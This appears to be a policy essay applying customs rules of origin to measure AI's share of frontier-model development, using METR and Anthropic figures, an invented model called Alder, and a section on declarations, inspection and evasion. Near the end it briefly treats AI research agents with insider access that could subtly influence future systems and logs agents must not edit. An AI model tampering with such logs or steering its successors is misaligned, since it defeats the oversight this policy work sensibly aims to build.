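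The evaluators then attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, again with wide uncertainty. They were confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, The Indian Express reports, and they thought that AI's part in the acceleration had increased over time. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence for the attribution, so the rest of the reasoning is hard to follow from outside. With compute ruled out, AI is the most likely explanation, but better ideas, new staff and an unusually good year remain possible explanations.

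Other estimates are lower, partly because they use different models. According to Infobae, the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times the earlier pace, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. These include three codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He adds that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. That argument fails when the internal models are included. A regulator without access to unreleased models could miss the acceleration almost entirely.

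METR gives two reasons its figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The figure could also be too low for future periods if AI automates more kinds of research. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind several times about possible obstacles.

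The redactions affect all of this. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

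McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them on commercial grounds and argues that an account of what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap". The second reason makes a causal test difficult, because the best evidence that AI caused a gain is a detailed explanation of how, and publishing it could speed up other developers too. Origin records, such as who bought which steel for a car, also contain trade secrets, but a rival cannot use them to build a better car.

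### AI's share of a year's gain

METR's figures allow a rough calculation of the share of recent progress that AI caused. If the earlier pace was 1 unit of progress a year, the current pace is 1.9 units. AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9-unit increase, or 0.72 units, which is 38 percent of the current pace.

This assumes that the contributions simply add. If they multiply, one way to split the acceleration 80 to 20 is to let AI raise the pace by a factor of 1.67 and everything else by 1.14. Without AI, the pace would be 1.14 instead of 1.9, so AI would account for 40 percent of the year's progress. The choice between adding and multiplying matters little here. The uncertainty in METR's inputs matters much more:

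| Current pace | AI causes 60% of the acceleration | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the earlier one | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 1.9 times | 28% | 38% | 47% |
| 2.8 times | 39% | 51% | 64% |

The bottom right cell is more than three times the top left one, and both are consistent with METR's published results if its 80 percent figure could be off by 20 points either way. A legal threshold of 50 percent would put some cells above the line and others below it. At Anthropic's threshold, where the pace of progress doubles, AI accounts for half of that year's progress if it is the whole reason for the doubling. A rule that applied when AI caused "most" of the gain would therefore take effect at about the same point.

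The 38 percent leaves out any help AI gave in the earlier period. Anthropic's engineers had a coding tool from February 2025, well before the acceleration that METR measured. If AI accounted for a tenth of the old pace, its share of current progress rises from 38 to 43 percent. METR compared two periods in which people used AI, and nobody can observe the pace of a company with no AI at all.

The 11-month waiting period also needs correcting, because it treated the whole 1.9 as AI's work. Without AI's 0.72 units, the pace would be 1.18, and 12 months of current progress would take a little over 19 months, so the developer would wait about 7 months.

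None of this shows who produced a particular model, because the 38 percent, like the 26 percent in the R&D Automation Index, is a company-wide average. To apply the figure to one project, a regulator would have to assume the project was typical, and a developer that wanted to escape the law would argue that it wasn't.

### How much faster are the researchers?

A regulator might prefer to measure something smaller than a whole company's progress, such as how much faster AI makes a researcher. The answer then depends on the assumed relationship between research work and progress, which economists call a production model.

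Kwa starts with the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic reported. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not speed up the other half. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, research output then rises by 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8 times.

He also tests whether the answer depends on how easily coding and other research work can substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers shift their time to whichever task limits progress, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI makes coding about 23 times faster per hour. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend nearly all day coding, and a speed-up of about 4 times is enough. The total gain still stays between roughly 2.75 and 3.1 in both cases. The eightfold rise rules out a strict bottleneck, in which extra code is useless without extra thinking, because code output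 could then double at most.

Kwa's estimate is less stable if the code has changed. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI systems may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines (plausibly 1.2 to 2.6) when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor of 1.8 lowers the estimate to around 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, and he warns that some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling.

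Cotra works in the other direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress and calculating how much research labour must speed up to produce it. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. She estimates 2.5 times as fast if methods supplied two thirds of the earlier progress and 3 times if they supplied half, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and she gives them equal weight, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the figure to about 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

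Kwa also gives a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If compute is unchanged, labour must then speed up by a factor of about 3.5 to double research speed.

| Assumption | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Labour is the only input | 2 |
| Greenblatt's formula, as Kwa applies it | About 3.5 |
| Cotra's estimate, before discoveries get harder | 4 to 9 |
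| Cotra's estimate, allowing for harder discoveries | Perhaps 10 |

These figures describe slightly different things, since Greenblatt's formula concerns the speed of research and Cotra also counts growth in training compute as progress. Both definitions are reasonable, and a statute that referred to AI "doubling the pace of AI research" without choosing between them could take effect when researchers work either 3.5 or 10 times faster.

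Asking staff directly does not settle the matter. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds that this fits her estimate surprisingly well. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Kwa recalls a METR experiment in which open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. That finding predates current tools, and inexperience explains part of it, but it shows how badly people can misjudge their own productivity.

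In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken 40 hours by hand. That is a 40-fold speed-up, but the researcher would never have spent a week on the chart, so the added value may be small. Estimates based on speed compare the new work with the same work done by hand, which in many cases nobody would have done.

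Estimates were also much lower only months earlier. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, even a 1.6-fold speed-up of all research labour would raise the pace by a factor of only 1.3. A legislature that had fixed a number in the spring would probably have wanted to revise it by the autumn, whether the estimates rose because of a sudden change or because the earlier ones were wrong.

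### Can a law assign mixed work?

These difficulties support a broader legal argument against any origin test for models. Law can assign origin to separate parts, but not to work that people and AI systems did together. In 2023, for example, the US Copyright Office protected a comic book's text and the arrangement of its pages, which a person had made, but not the individual images, which an image generator had produced. If a researcher and an AI system revise an experiment over 40 exchanges, each responding to the other's last suggestion, their contributions can't be separated this way. A developer facing criminal penalties could fairly complain that it had no way of knowing in advance whether its project would pass the test.

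The argument is strong against a rule that depends on a percentage of the gain. If competent evaluators with 11 weeks of access can only estimate the pace as between 1.3 and 3, a court should not convict anyone over the difference between 49 and 51 percent. The argument is weaker against tests that use facts a developer can observe, such as whether an AI system chose the research question. Disagreement about borderline cases does not make such a test meaningless.

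Trade lawyers could also reply that their own rules have never identified the true origin of goods. Customs assigns a shirt made in three countries to one of them because the form requires a single country. Three governments negotiated the 75 percent threshold for cars. Importers accept such conventions when they can learn the rule in advance and it applies to everyone. By that standard, an origin test for models must be clear and hard to manipulate, but it need not identify a model's true origin.

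The reply works only if the convention roughly serves the law's purpose. A slightly arbitrary car rule still moves some production to North America. A cost-based rule for models could become more lenient as AI did more of the work, since prices fall as the systems improve. Mistakes may also be harder to undo. An importer who wins an appeal can recover overpaid duty, but a misclassified model may already have helped to train its successor by the time anyone corrects the record.

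One part of trade law, anti-dumping, does address cause. Before a government imposes anti-dumping duties, it has to find that the cheap imports injured its own industry, and WTO rules forbid it to blame them for harm from other causes, such as falling demand. In a 2001 dispute over Japanese hot-rolled steel, the WTO's Appellate Body held that investigators must separate the effects of other factors from those of the imports, but it did not prescribe a method. Investigators do not have to assign each factor a percentage. Anthropic's second condition, which excludes acceleration due to compute or other inputs, has much the same form.

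In a US anti-dumping case, the Commerce Department calculates how far the import price is below the home price, which is mostly accounting, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports caused injury to the domestic industry. No duty applies unless both find against the importer. A law on AI self-improvement could divide the work in the same way. One body would periodically judge whether AI had substantially sped up a developer's work, using evidence like METR's and accepting a range instead of a precise figure. If it had, a second body would apply an origin test to the developer's individual projects, with rules about tools and operations that the engineers could check before they started.

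## One model put through every test

An agency applying an origin test to individual projects would first have to choose the test, and the choice can decide the result. This section uses an invented model, Alder, with invented costs. The figures for its code, its research tasks and its developer's pace of progress match those reported for Anthropic, so Alder is probably a fair stand-in for a current leading model.

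Alder cost $1,000 million to develop.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Final training run | $200 million |
| Computing for experiments | $450 million |
| Staff | $250 million |
| Bought data | $50 million |
| Running AI assistants | $50 million |

AI agents directed $150 million worth of experiments, one third of the total by cost. AI systems also wrote 80 percent of the merged code, produced 40 percent of the post-training data and led 26 percent of the research tasks. Researchers chose the questions and the recipe for the final run, and people approved the run.

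### Eleven results for Alder

In this table, "over" means that a law using that test and threshold would count Alder, or its gain over its predecessor, as AI-produced.

| Test | Result | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems treated as indirect materials | 0% | Under | Under | Under |
| Cost of the assistants | 5% | Under | Under | Under |
| Cost of the assistants compared with staff | 16.7% | Over | Under | Under |
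| Cost of the assistants and the experiments they directed | 20% | Over | Under | Under |
| Research tasks that AI led | 26% | Over | Over | Under |
| Progress that AI caused | 38% | Over | Over | Under |
| Post-training data that AI produced | 40% | Over | Over | Under |
| Merged code that AI wrote | 80% | Over | Over | Over |
| Substantial transformation | Human-made | – | – | – |
| Process | Human-made | – | – | – |
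| Direct product | Covered | – | – | – |

The 10 and 25 percent thresholds are the two export-control limits, and 50 percent fits the ordinary idea that a product is "mostly" from somewhere. The USMCA's tolerance is also 10 percent, up from 7 percent under NAFTA, according to the law firm White & Case (2019). BIS exempts an item at exactly 10 or 25 percent, so a share equal to a threshold does not count as over it.

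The first row is 0 percent because customs rules don't count tools. AI-written data might count as a material, but its cost is part of the $50 million spent on assistants, so the share still couldn't exceed 5 percent. The third row leaves out chips and data and divides $50 million by the $300 million spent on assistants and staff. The fourth divides $200 million by the whole budget.

Exempting safety work would lower the share only slightly, from 20 percent to 18.7 percent. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and 12 percent of the part used for research carried out by AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. At the same rates, Alder's developer could exclude $27 million of experiments, $18 million of which were AI-directed.

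The last three tests do not use a percentage threshold. Alder counts as human-made under substantial transformation if ordering the final run is enough to make it human work. It is also human-made under a process rule based on who chose the question and who decided what entered the training run. A stricter process rule, modelled on yarn-forward, would count Alder as AI-produced because AI agents designed some of the experiments. The direct product test covers Alder because its engineers could hardly have trained it without the AI-written code.

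### Counting tasks, progress and code

Some of these results could move a long way without any change in how the developer built Alder.

The 26 percent is one point over the 25 percent line and depends on how the work is divided into tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how Anthropic reached its figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

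Suppose Alder's developer sorts its research into 50 equally weighted types of task and finds that AI led 13 of them, or 26 percent. If it merges four of the AI-led types into one, AI led 10 of 47, or about 21 percent, and Alder is under the line. The definition of "led" matters even more, because including work in which AI only collaborated would probably put Alder over every line in the table.

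The 38 percent assumes that the developer now improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR estimated for Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. He argues that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, because ideas are worth little until someone tests them. When he counts that extra computing power as a separate cause, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. At exactly half, AI would account for 0.45 of every 1.9 units of progress, or just under 24 percent, which would put Alder back under the 25 percent line.

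But if the company bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI arguably caused that part of the acceleration too. A statute would have to specify whether to count it as AI's contribution. This matters a great deal for Alder because experiments are the largest item in the budget.

The regulator's scale for measuring progress can move the result in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubled progress as two years' progress in one year. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. A year of doubled progress therefore brings an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one.

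If Alder's developer has the same ninefold baseline, a year at 1.9 times the baseline pace produces a 65-fold increase. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be 1.18 times the baseline and the increase 13-fold. AI's share is 38 percent if the regulator compares the two rates, but about 79 percent if it compares the two increases. Comparing rates is more sensible, since capabilities tend to grow by multiplication, but a statute that mentioned only "the increase in capability" would allow either method.

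Measuring researchers' speed instead of overall progress would also raise AI's share. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall progress doubles when AI makes research labour about five times as fast. At that point, AI would account for half of the progress but four fifths of the research work.

The 80 percent figure for code is easier to measure but is probably less informative about Alder. According to a guess in a post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so more code may only wait for a reviewer.

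Anthropic's August risk report gives a real example of the same split. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but the company estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Under a 50 percent threshold, that work would count as AI-produced when measured by the share of code Claude wrote, but not when measured by the share of output that depended on Claude.

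### Changing one fact at a time

Each of the following changes starts from the original version of Alder.

| Change | Test that flips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistants' price falls tenfold | Assistants compared with staff | 16.7%, over the 10% line | 2%, under it |
| The developer fine-tunes an older model | Assistants and the experiments they directed | 20%, under the 25% line | 30%, over it |
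| The developer fine-tunes an older model | Substantial transformation | New, human-made model | Probably no new model |
| AI agents choose the final recipe | Assistants and the computing they directed | 20%, under the 25% line | 40%, over it |
| AI agents choose the final recipe | Process | Human-made | AI-produced |

**The assistants' price falls tenfold.** The assistants do the same work for $5 million instead of $50 million, and the total cost falls to $955 million. Their share of cost drops from 5 to 0.5 percent, but 5 percent was already below every threshold. With the experiments they directed included, their share is 16 percent instead of 20, which changes no verdict. The comparison with staff falls much further, from 16.7 to 2 percent. Leaving out chips made that comparison look like the best of the cost formulas, but it also makes the result more sensitive to the price of AI work.

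The export-control rule on fair market prices would not help if the price fell for everyone. But BIS also allows companies to use historic values in these calculations. A statute on models could require historic values and so keep Alder's assistants at $50 million, but this would fail once the developer adopted a system with no earlier price.

**The developer fine-tunes an older model.** Suppose the developer buys another company's finished model and spends the same $1,000 million improving it. The older model also cost $1,000 million, with the same breakdown as Alder's except that AI agents directed $350 million of its experiments. Adding the $50 million for assistants brings its AI share to $400 million, or 40 percent. Tracing both models gives an AI share of $600 million out of $2,000 million, or 30 percent.

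The result of roll-up, as in the USMCA text published by Global Affairs Canada, depends on the threshold. With a 50 percent line, the older model would count as human-made, so its $400 million of AI work would not be counted. Alder's reported share would fall to 10 percent, half the original figure, although the model now contains more AI work.

With a 25 percent line, the older model would count as AI-made, and rounding its AI share up to 100 percent would give Alder an AI share of 60 percent. The USMCA is more generous, because a producer can still get credit for some regional content inside a part that fails its own test. If a law on models gave the same credit for human work inside an AI-made model, Alder's AI share would be 30 percent. Copying the treaty would therefore help the developer whether the older model passed its test or failed it, because the law would ignore AI work in the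 first case and count human work in the second.

Under the substantial transformation test, Alder would probably count as the same article as the older model and keep that model's origin, no matter who did the $1,000 million of new work. The figures for tasks, code, post-training data and cause would not change, because they all measure the new work.

**AI agents choose the final recipe.** People still approve the run, but AI agents now decide what goes into it. That reverses the result of the process test, because deciding what enters the training run is one of the test's two listed operations. AI's share of the cost also rises to 40 percent if the law attributes computing power to whoever directed it, because the $200 million final run then counts as an AI cost.

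In a sample of 15,000 research tasks, one more AI-led task raises the AI-led share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, even if that task is the decision that determined how good Alder is. The shares of code and data do not change. Under the substantial transformation test, Alder still counts as human-made because a person ordered the run.

### Choosing the test before the threshold

A bill with a limit of 50 percent AI content by code would cover Alder. A bill with a limit of 10 percent by cost sounds stricter, but it would not cover Alder if it counted only the cost of the assistants. Legislators who negotiated the percentage before choosing what to measure could spend months on a number that had little effect on which models the law covered.

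Lowering the threshold does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the developer dismisses all its staff and AI agents build the next model. Spending on assistants doubles to $100 million, other costs stay the same, and the total is $800 million. Counting only the assistants, AI's share is 12.5 percent, so under a law with a 25 percent threshold, a model that no human worked on would count as human-made. With a 10 percent threshold, it would count as AI-made, but only until prices fell again. If the price of assistants fell tenfold, AI's share would be 1.4 percent.

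Anthropic's policy covers this case without calculating a share. One of its conditions is that AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. If Alder's whole staff budget paid for such people, AI that replaced them could cost up to $1,250 million and still meet that condition.

The direct product test has trouble at the other extreme, where AI contributed very little. If people built a model by hand, except that an AI system wrote one data-cleaning program the training depended on, the test would treat it the same as Alder and the model that nobody worked on.

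A drafter could start with about a dozen projects, some of them real, and decide which ones the law should cover before calculating any percentages. Alder is a good one to include because people will disagree about it. The process test doesn't cover Alder until AI agents choose the recipe, which suits a law meant to keep people in charge of research. A law meant to slow progress might use a test by cause, despite that test's wide margins, to cover Alder from the start.

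The threshold can then go in a gap between the projects the law should cover and those it should not. If the test counts research tasks and the projects have AI shares of 4, 7, 26 and 70 percent, a line at 15 percent is safer than one at 25. A developer at 26 percent could get under a 25 percent line by merging a few task categories, but would have to change how it did research to get under 15.

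## Declaring, checking and evading origin

Wherever a legislature sets the threshold for AI contribution, the developer supplies most of the figures that decide whether a model crosses it. Customs officials have a similar problem, because nobody can tell where a shirt was sewn by looking at it. They rely on signed statements, check some of them and punish false ones. Some traders still lie, and others rearrange production so that they can truthfully claim a more favorable origin. A developer under a limit on AI self-improvement could likewise misreport how much AI contributed, or rearrange its work so that it can truthfully report a smaller contribution.

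### How importers prove origin

US importers declare where their goods come from and Customs verifies the declarations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules of Origin* (2026). Goods with a wrong declaration can be delayed, detained or refused, and a fraudulent declaration can lead to fines or a criminal investigation.

An importer needs a certification of origin to get the lower tariff under the USMCA. The producer, exporter or importer may write it. The certification identifies the goods and the origin test they passed, and it can cover repeated shipments of the same goods for up to a year. The importer and whoever signed the certification must keep the supporting records for at least five years.

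A producer often depends on its suppliers' statements. The Mexican lamp factory may not know where its North American supplier got the metal for a switch, so it asks the supplier to declare whether the switch originates in the region. If that declaration is false, the factory's own certification may be false too, even though the factory acted honestly.

Customs can send the producer written questions or ask to visit the factory. A producer may refuse a visit, but its customers can then lose the lower tariff. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026) lists documents that help support a claim, including bills of materials, production records, evidence of the factory's capacity, and records of input purchases and shipping routes. Evidence of capacity is especially useful because a workshop with ten sewing machines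 can't have made a million shirts in a month.

Importers who are unsure of a product's origin can ask for an advance ruling. The USMCA gives officials 120 days to issue one after they have the necessary information, whereas Philips waited 15 months under the procurement rules.

Penalties depend on the importer's state of mind. If an importer declares the wrong origin for the $100,000 shipment of shirts and avoids the extra 25 percent duty, customs can collect the unpaid $25,000 and add a penalty. The maximum penalty is twice the unpaid duty for negligence ($50,000), four times for gross negligence ($100,000), and the full value of the shirts on the US market for fraud. An importer who reports an honest mistake before learning of an investigation normally owes only the duty and interest.

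The Congressional Research Service also reports that no US statute sets out how to determine non-preferential origin, except for textiles and clothing, so Customs decides case by case. Customs last tried to standardise its approach in 2008 but dropped the proposal after businesses and others objected that it could raise compliance costs. A manufacturer can therefore do a little work on a Chinese product in a country with a lower tariff, declare that country as the origin, and learn only later whether Customs considers the work a substantial transformation. Some members of Congress have proposed that officials also consider how much value the work adds and whether the manufacturer has ties to companies that face the higher tariff.

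### Chinese goods that pass through Vietnam

The best evidence on how much trade evades the rules comes from the tariffs the United States put on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. Vietnam's exports to the United States rose by $52.8 billion between 2018 and 2021. Some of that growth came from new factories there, and some from Chinese goods that only passed through.

In *Exports in Disguise?*, Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues tried to separate the two using records of individual shipments. They looked for the same narrowly defined product entering a Vietnamese province from China and leaving that province for the United States in the same three months, and counted the smaller of the two amounts as rerouted. If a province imported $3 million of a certain cabinet from China and exported $5 million of it to the United States, they counted $3 million as rerouted.

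| Where the imports and exports must match | Share of exports to the US, 2018 | Share in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| In the same province | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| In the same firm | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Matching imports to exports across a whole country overcounts relabeled goods. In 2021, clothing makers in two Vietnamese provinces imported combed wool yarn from China, while a Swiss-owned factory in another province exported most of the yarn that went to the United States. A national match would treat the exported yarn as Chinese. Matching within one firm misses goods that companies cooperate to relabel. In a 2021 case, US Customs found that a cabinet company had evaded duties with goods from a network of Chinese suppliers, and all the firms involved operated in one Vietnamese province.

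Iyoha and colleagues therefore prefer the provincial measure, which attributes 8.8 percent of the export growth to rerouting, compared with 21.1 percent under the national measure. They found that the average tariff increase, about 12.5 percentage points, raised the rerouted share by 1.74 points. Newly established firms accounted for nearly all of the rise in rerouting, and Chinese and Hong Kong owners accounted for more than half of it. A match is still not proof of rerouting, since a firm might have had a legitimate reason to import and export the same product.

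The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) argues that evasion is far larger than cautious counts of individual shipments suggest. It reports five annual estimates of goods that may have entered the United States under a false origin, from Goldman Sachs, the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the Commerce Department and the supply-chain firms Exiger and Altana. The document is advocacy, but it explains how it arrived at its numbers. It acknowledges that wider tariff differences since 2025 can give exporters more reason to evade, but says it is too early to tell whether evasion has grown, because the administration has also tightened enforcement.

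| Estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Rerouting, modelled from 2023 trade flows |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $60 billion | Products in which China lost US market share while a third country bought more from China and sold more to the United States |
| Exiger | $75 billion | Midpoint between $51.1 billion of suspicious shipments and a possible total of $100 billion |
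| Commerce Department | $109 billion | Lost Chinese sales of products that Americans bought more of from other countries |
| Altana | $303 billion | Goods that moved from one facility through another on the way to the United States |

The largest estimate is more than seven times the smallest, mostly because the broader methods include lawful changes. If a company closes a factory in China and opens one in Thailand, the Commerce Department's $109 billion estimate could include the new factory's sales. The department also produced a narrower estimate, adapted from the Vietnam study, of $67 billion in goods routed through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025.

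Arnold & Porter warns that companies that lawfully moved production out of China may now face more scrutiny, because the White House treats changes in trade flows as a sign of possible evasion. *Transshipment Crackdowns Won’t Fix the U.S.-China Trade Imbalance* (Grant-Chapman, 2026) compares transshipment with real shifts in supply chains and disputes the White House's diagnosis. Fortune (2026) mentions a different measure, the $112 billion gap between what China reported sending to the United States and what the United States reported receiving.

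A regulator of AI developers could use both methods. It could compare the computing power that a company's AI agents used with the amounts declared for individual projects, much as economists compare Chinese and American trade figures. If agents used 100 units and the declarations add up to 60, the company would have to account for the other 40. The regulator should also match records by project, because relying on company-wide totals would repeat the mistake with the wool yarn. An AI system may have run 10,000 experiments on a speech product, none of which contributed to the gain in question.

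### The 40 percent transshipment tariff

President Trump's July 31 order, *Further Modifying the Reciprocal Tariff Rates* (White House, 2025), set a 40 percent duty on goods that Customs found had been transshipped to evade the new country tariffs. This duty replaced the rate for the goods' true country of origin, but other duties and penalties still applied, and Customs could not use any legal discretion it had to reduce the penalties. The government also had to publish, every six months, a list of countries and facilities involved in evasion. The order did not define how much work in a third country would be enough to avoid the duty.

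The duty is no longer in force. Trump had imposed it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs (DLA Piper, *US Supreme Court holds IEEPA does not authorize tariffs*, 2026). Trump ended all tariffs under the act the same day, and Customs stopped collecting them on goods entering from February 24 (White & Case, *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following Supreme Court decision*, 2026). By November the government was processing about $138.3 billion in refunds (National Law Review, *Tariff-ied!*, 2026).

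The administration has since turned to another statute. On November 25 the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 13 countries and the EU, but Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) notes that they have no effective date. The older penalties for false origin claims did not depend on the emergency powers act and remain available.

Even while it was in force, the 40 percent special duty deterred some exporters less than others. Goods from Laos already faced a 40 percent tariff under the same order. A Laotian exporter that falsely claimed British origin to get the 10 percent rate saved 30 percentage points if Customs missed it. If Customs caught it, it owed only the 40 percent it should have paid anyway, though it could also face a fine.

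A law on models could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer hides its use of AI to avoid a 90-day wait, and the penalty is to serve those 90 days. The developer then loses nothing by trying. If regulators catch one false declaration in five, the penalty would have to exceed 450 days for developers who hide their AI use to wait longer, on average, than those who declare it. A large fine is probably more practical, and a lighter penalty for developers who correct their own mistakes would encourage them to come forward.

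### When a stricter rule has less effect

Traders can also respond to an origin rule by giving up the lower tariff it offers. The economists Keith Head, Thierry Mayer and Marc Melitz argue that tightening a content requirement raises the regional share of a product up to a point, then lowers it, because more firms pay the ordinary tariff and buy their parts wherever they are cheapest. They call this pattern a Laffer curve, after the idea that a very high tax rate can bring in less money than a moderate one.

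Suppose three carmakers would each use 60 percent regional parts if there were no rule. The ordinary tariff is $750 per car. Each extra percentage point of regional parts costs the first carmaker $40 per car, the second $60 and the third $100.

| Required regional share | Carmakers that comply | Average regional share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 60% |
| 65% | 3 | 65% |
| 70% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 75% | 1 | 65% |
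| 80% | 0 | 60% |

At 70 percent, the third carmaker would have to spend $1,000 to save $750, so it goes back to its old suppliers. At 80 percent, even the first would have to spend $800 to save $750, so the rule has no effect on anyone's purchases. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that businesses may not meet preferential rules if compliance costs more than the benefit is worth, and may then buy from cheaper countries outside the agreement.

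A waiting period for AI-produced gains would work the same way. A developer whose AI share is 60 percent might cut it to 50 to avoid a 90-day wait. If the law set the line at 10 percent, the developer might accept the wait and let AI do 90 percent of the work, since it would wait the same 90 days at 60 percent. The sliding scale from the section on value shares, with a day of waiting for each percentage point, would avoid this problem because every cut would shorten the wait.

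An importer whose goods do not qualify for a tariff preference can pay the ordinary tariff, but a ban has no equivalent fallback. A developer that could not comply would have to stop the work, move it to a country without the ban, or conceal it. A stricter ban is harder to comply with, which makes these alternatives more attractive, so a regulator would need stronger checks than customs uses for a tariff preference. A licence with heavy safeguards would give a developer a lawful way to declare that AI had produced a gain. Without one, an honest declaration could mean admitting to a breach of the ban.

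### A declaration for models

Companies do not yet report the information that a regulator would need. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting, by anyone from leading AI labs to hardware vendors, of how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's voluntary automation index covers only part of the first of these.

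The three gaps could become the main items on a signed declaration for each new model.

| The developer declares | Supporting record | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which research tasks AI led | Task records for each project | Interview the people who supposedly led the others |
| Computing power for AI-directed experiments | Logs of who designed and launched each job | Compare the total with the data centre's own meters |
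| Which ideas produced the gain, and who proposed them | Dated proposals and test results | Train a small model without one idea and compare the scores |

The declaration should also name the predecessor model, the tests that measured the gain and any outside company that supplied weights, data or training methods. A senior officer would sign it. Like the lamp factory, the developer would need declarations from its suppliers, so a company that sold it 50,000 worked solutions would have to state whether people or AI systems wrote them.

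Keeping records for five years may not be enough for a model. A customs record concerns one shipment, but a model can contribute to its successors for much longer than five years, and rounding its AI share up or down would distort their shares too. The developer should keep a model's records for as long as later models build on it, plus a few years.

A useful log of AI agents' work would record which system acted, who instructed it, what it changed, how much computing power it used and who approved the result. The agents must not be able to edit the log. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside a lab have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. A developer could send the regulator a fingerprint of each day's log, as it could for a file of weights. The regulator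 could then detect later changes to the log without holding the company's secrets.

A fingerprint cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. An engineer could copy an AI system's proposal into a document under her own name, much like sewing a new label into a finished shirt. The regulator could look for results that the named people had no time to produce. If 40 researchers claim to have designed 6,000 experiments in a month of 20 working days, they would have averaged 7.5 each per day.

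Timing could be another clue. According to the White House, Exiger treats a product's departure from a third country within 90 days of arrival as a sign that it may have only passed through. For models, a regulator could measure how long a person takes to approve an AI system's proposal. Someone who approves a 40-page plan in 20 seconds has not reviewed it, although a slow approval doesn't prove that anyone read the plan.

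A developer might also move the AI work to another company. Suppose a subsidiary abroad uses AI agents to find a better training recipe, then sells the developer a 12-page description. The developer's own staff could truthfully say that they had used no AI. The proposals in Congress would consider a manufacturer's ties to companies facing higher tariffs. Similarly, the law could treat work by related companies as the developer's own, and require a supplier declaration for recipes bought from anyone else.

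### Inspectors who stay

Factory visits suit products that stay the same for years. A model developer may replace its best system several times before a visiting inspector learns how the company works, so inspectors based at the company would be more useful. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at operating nuclear power plants.

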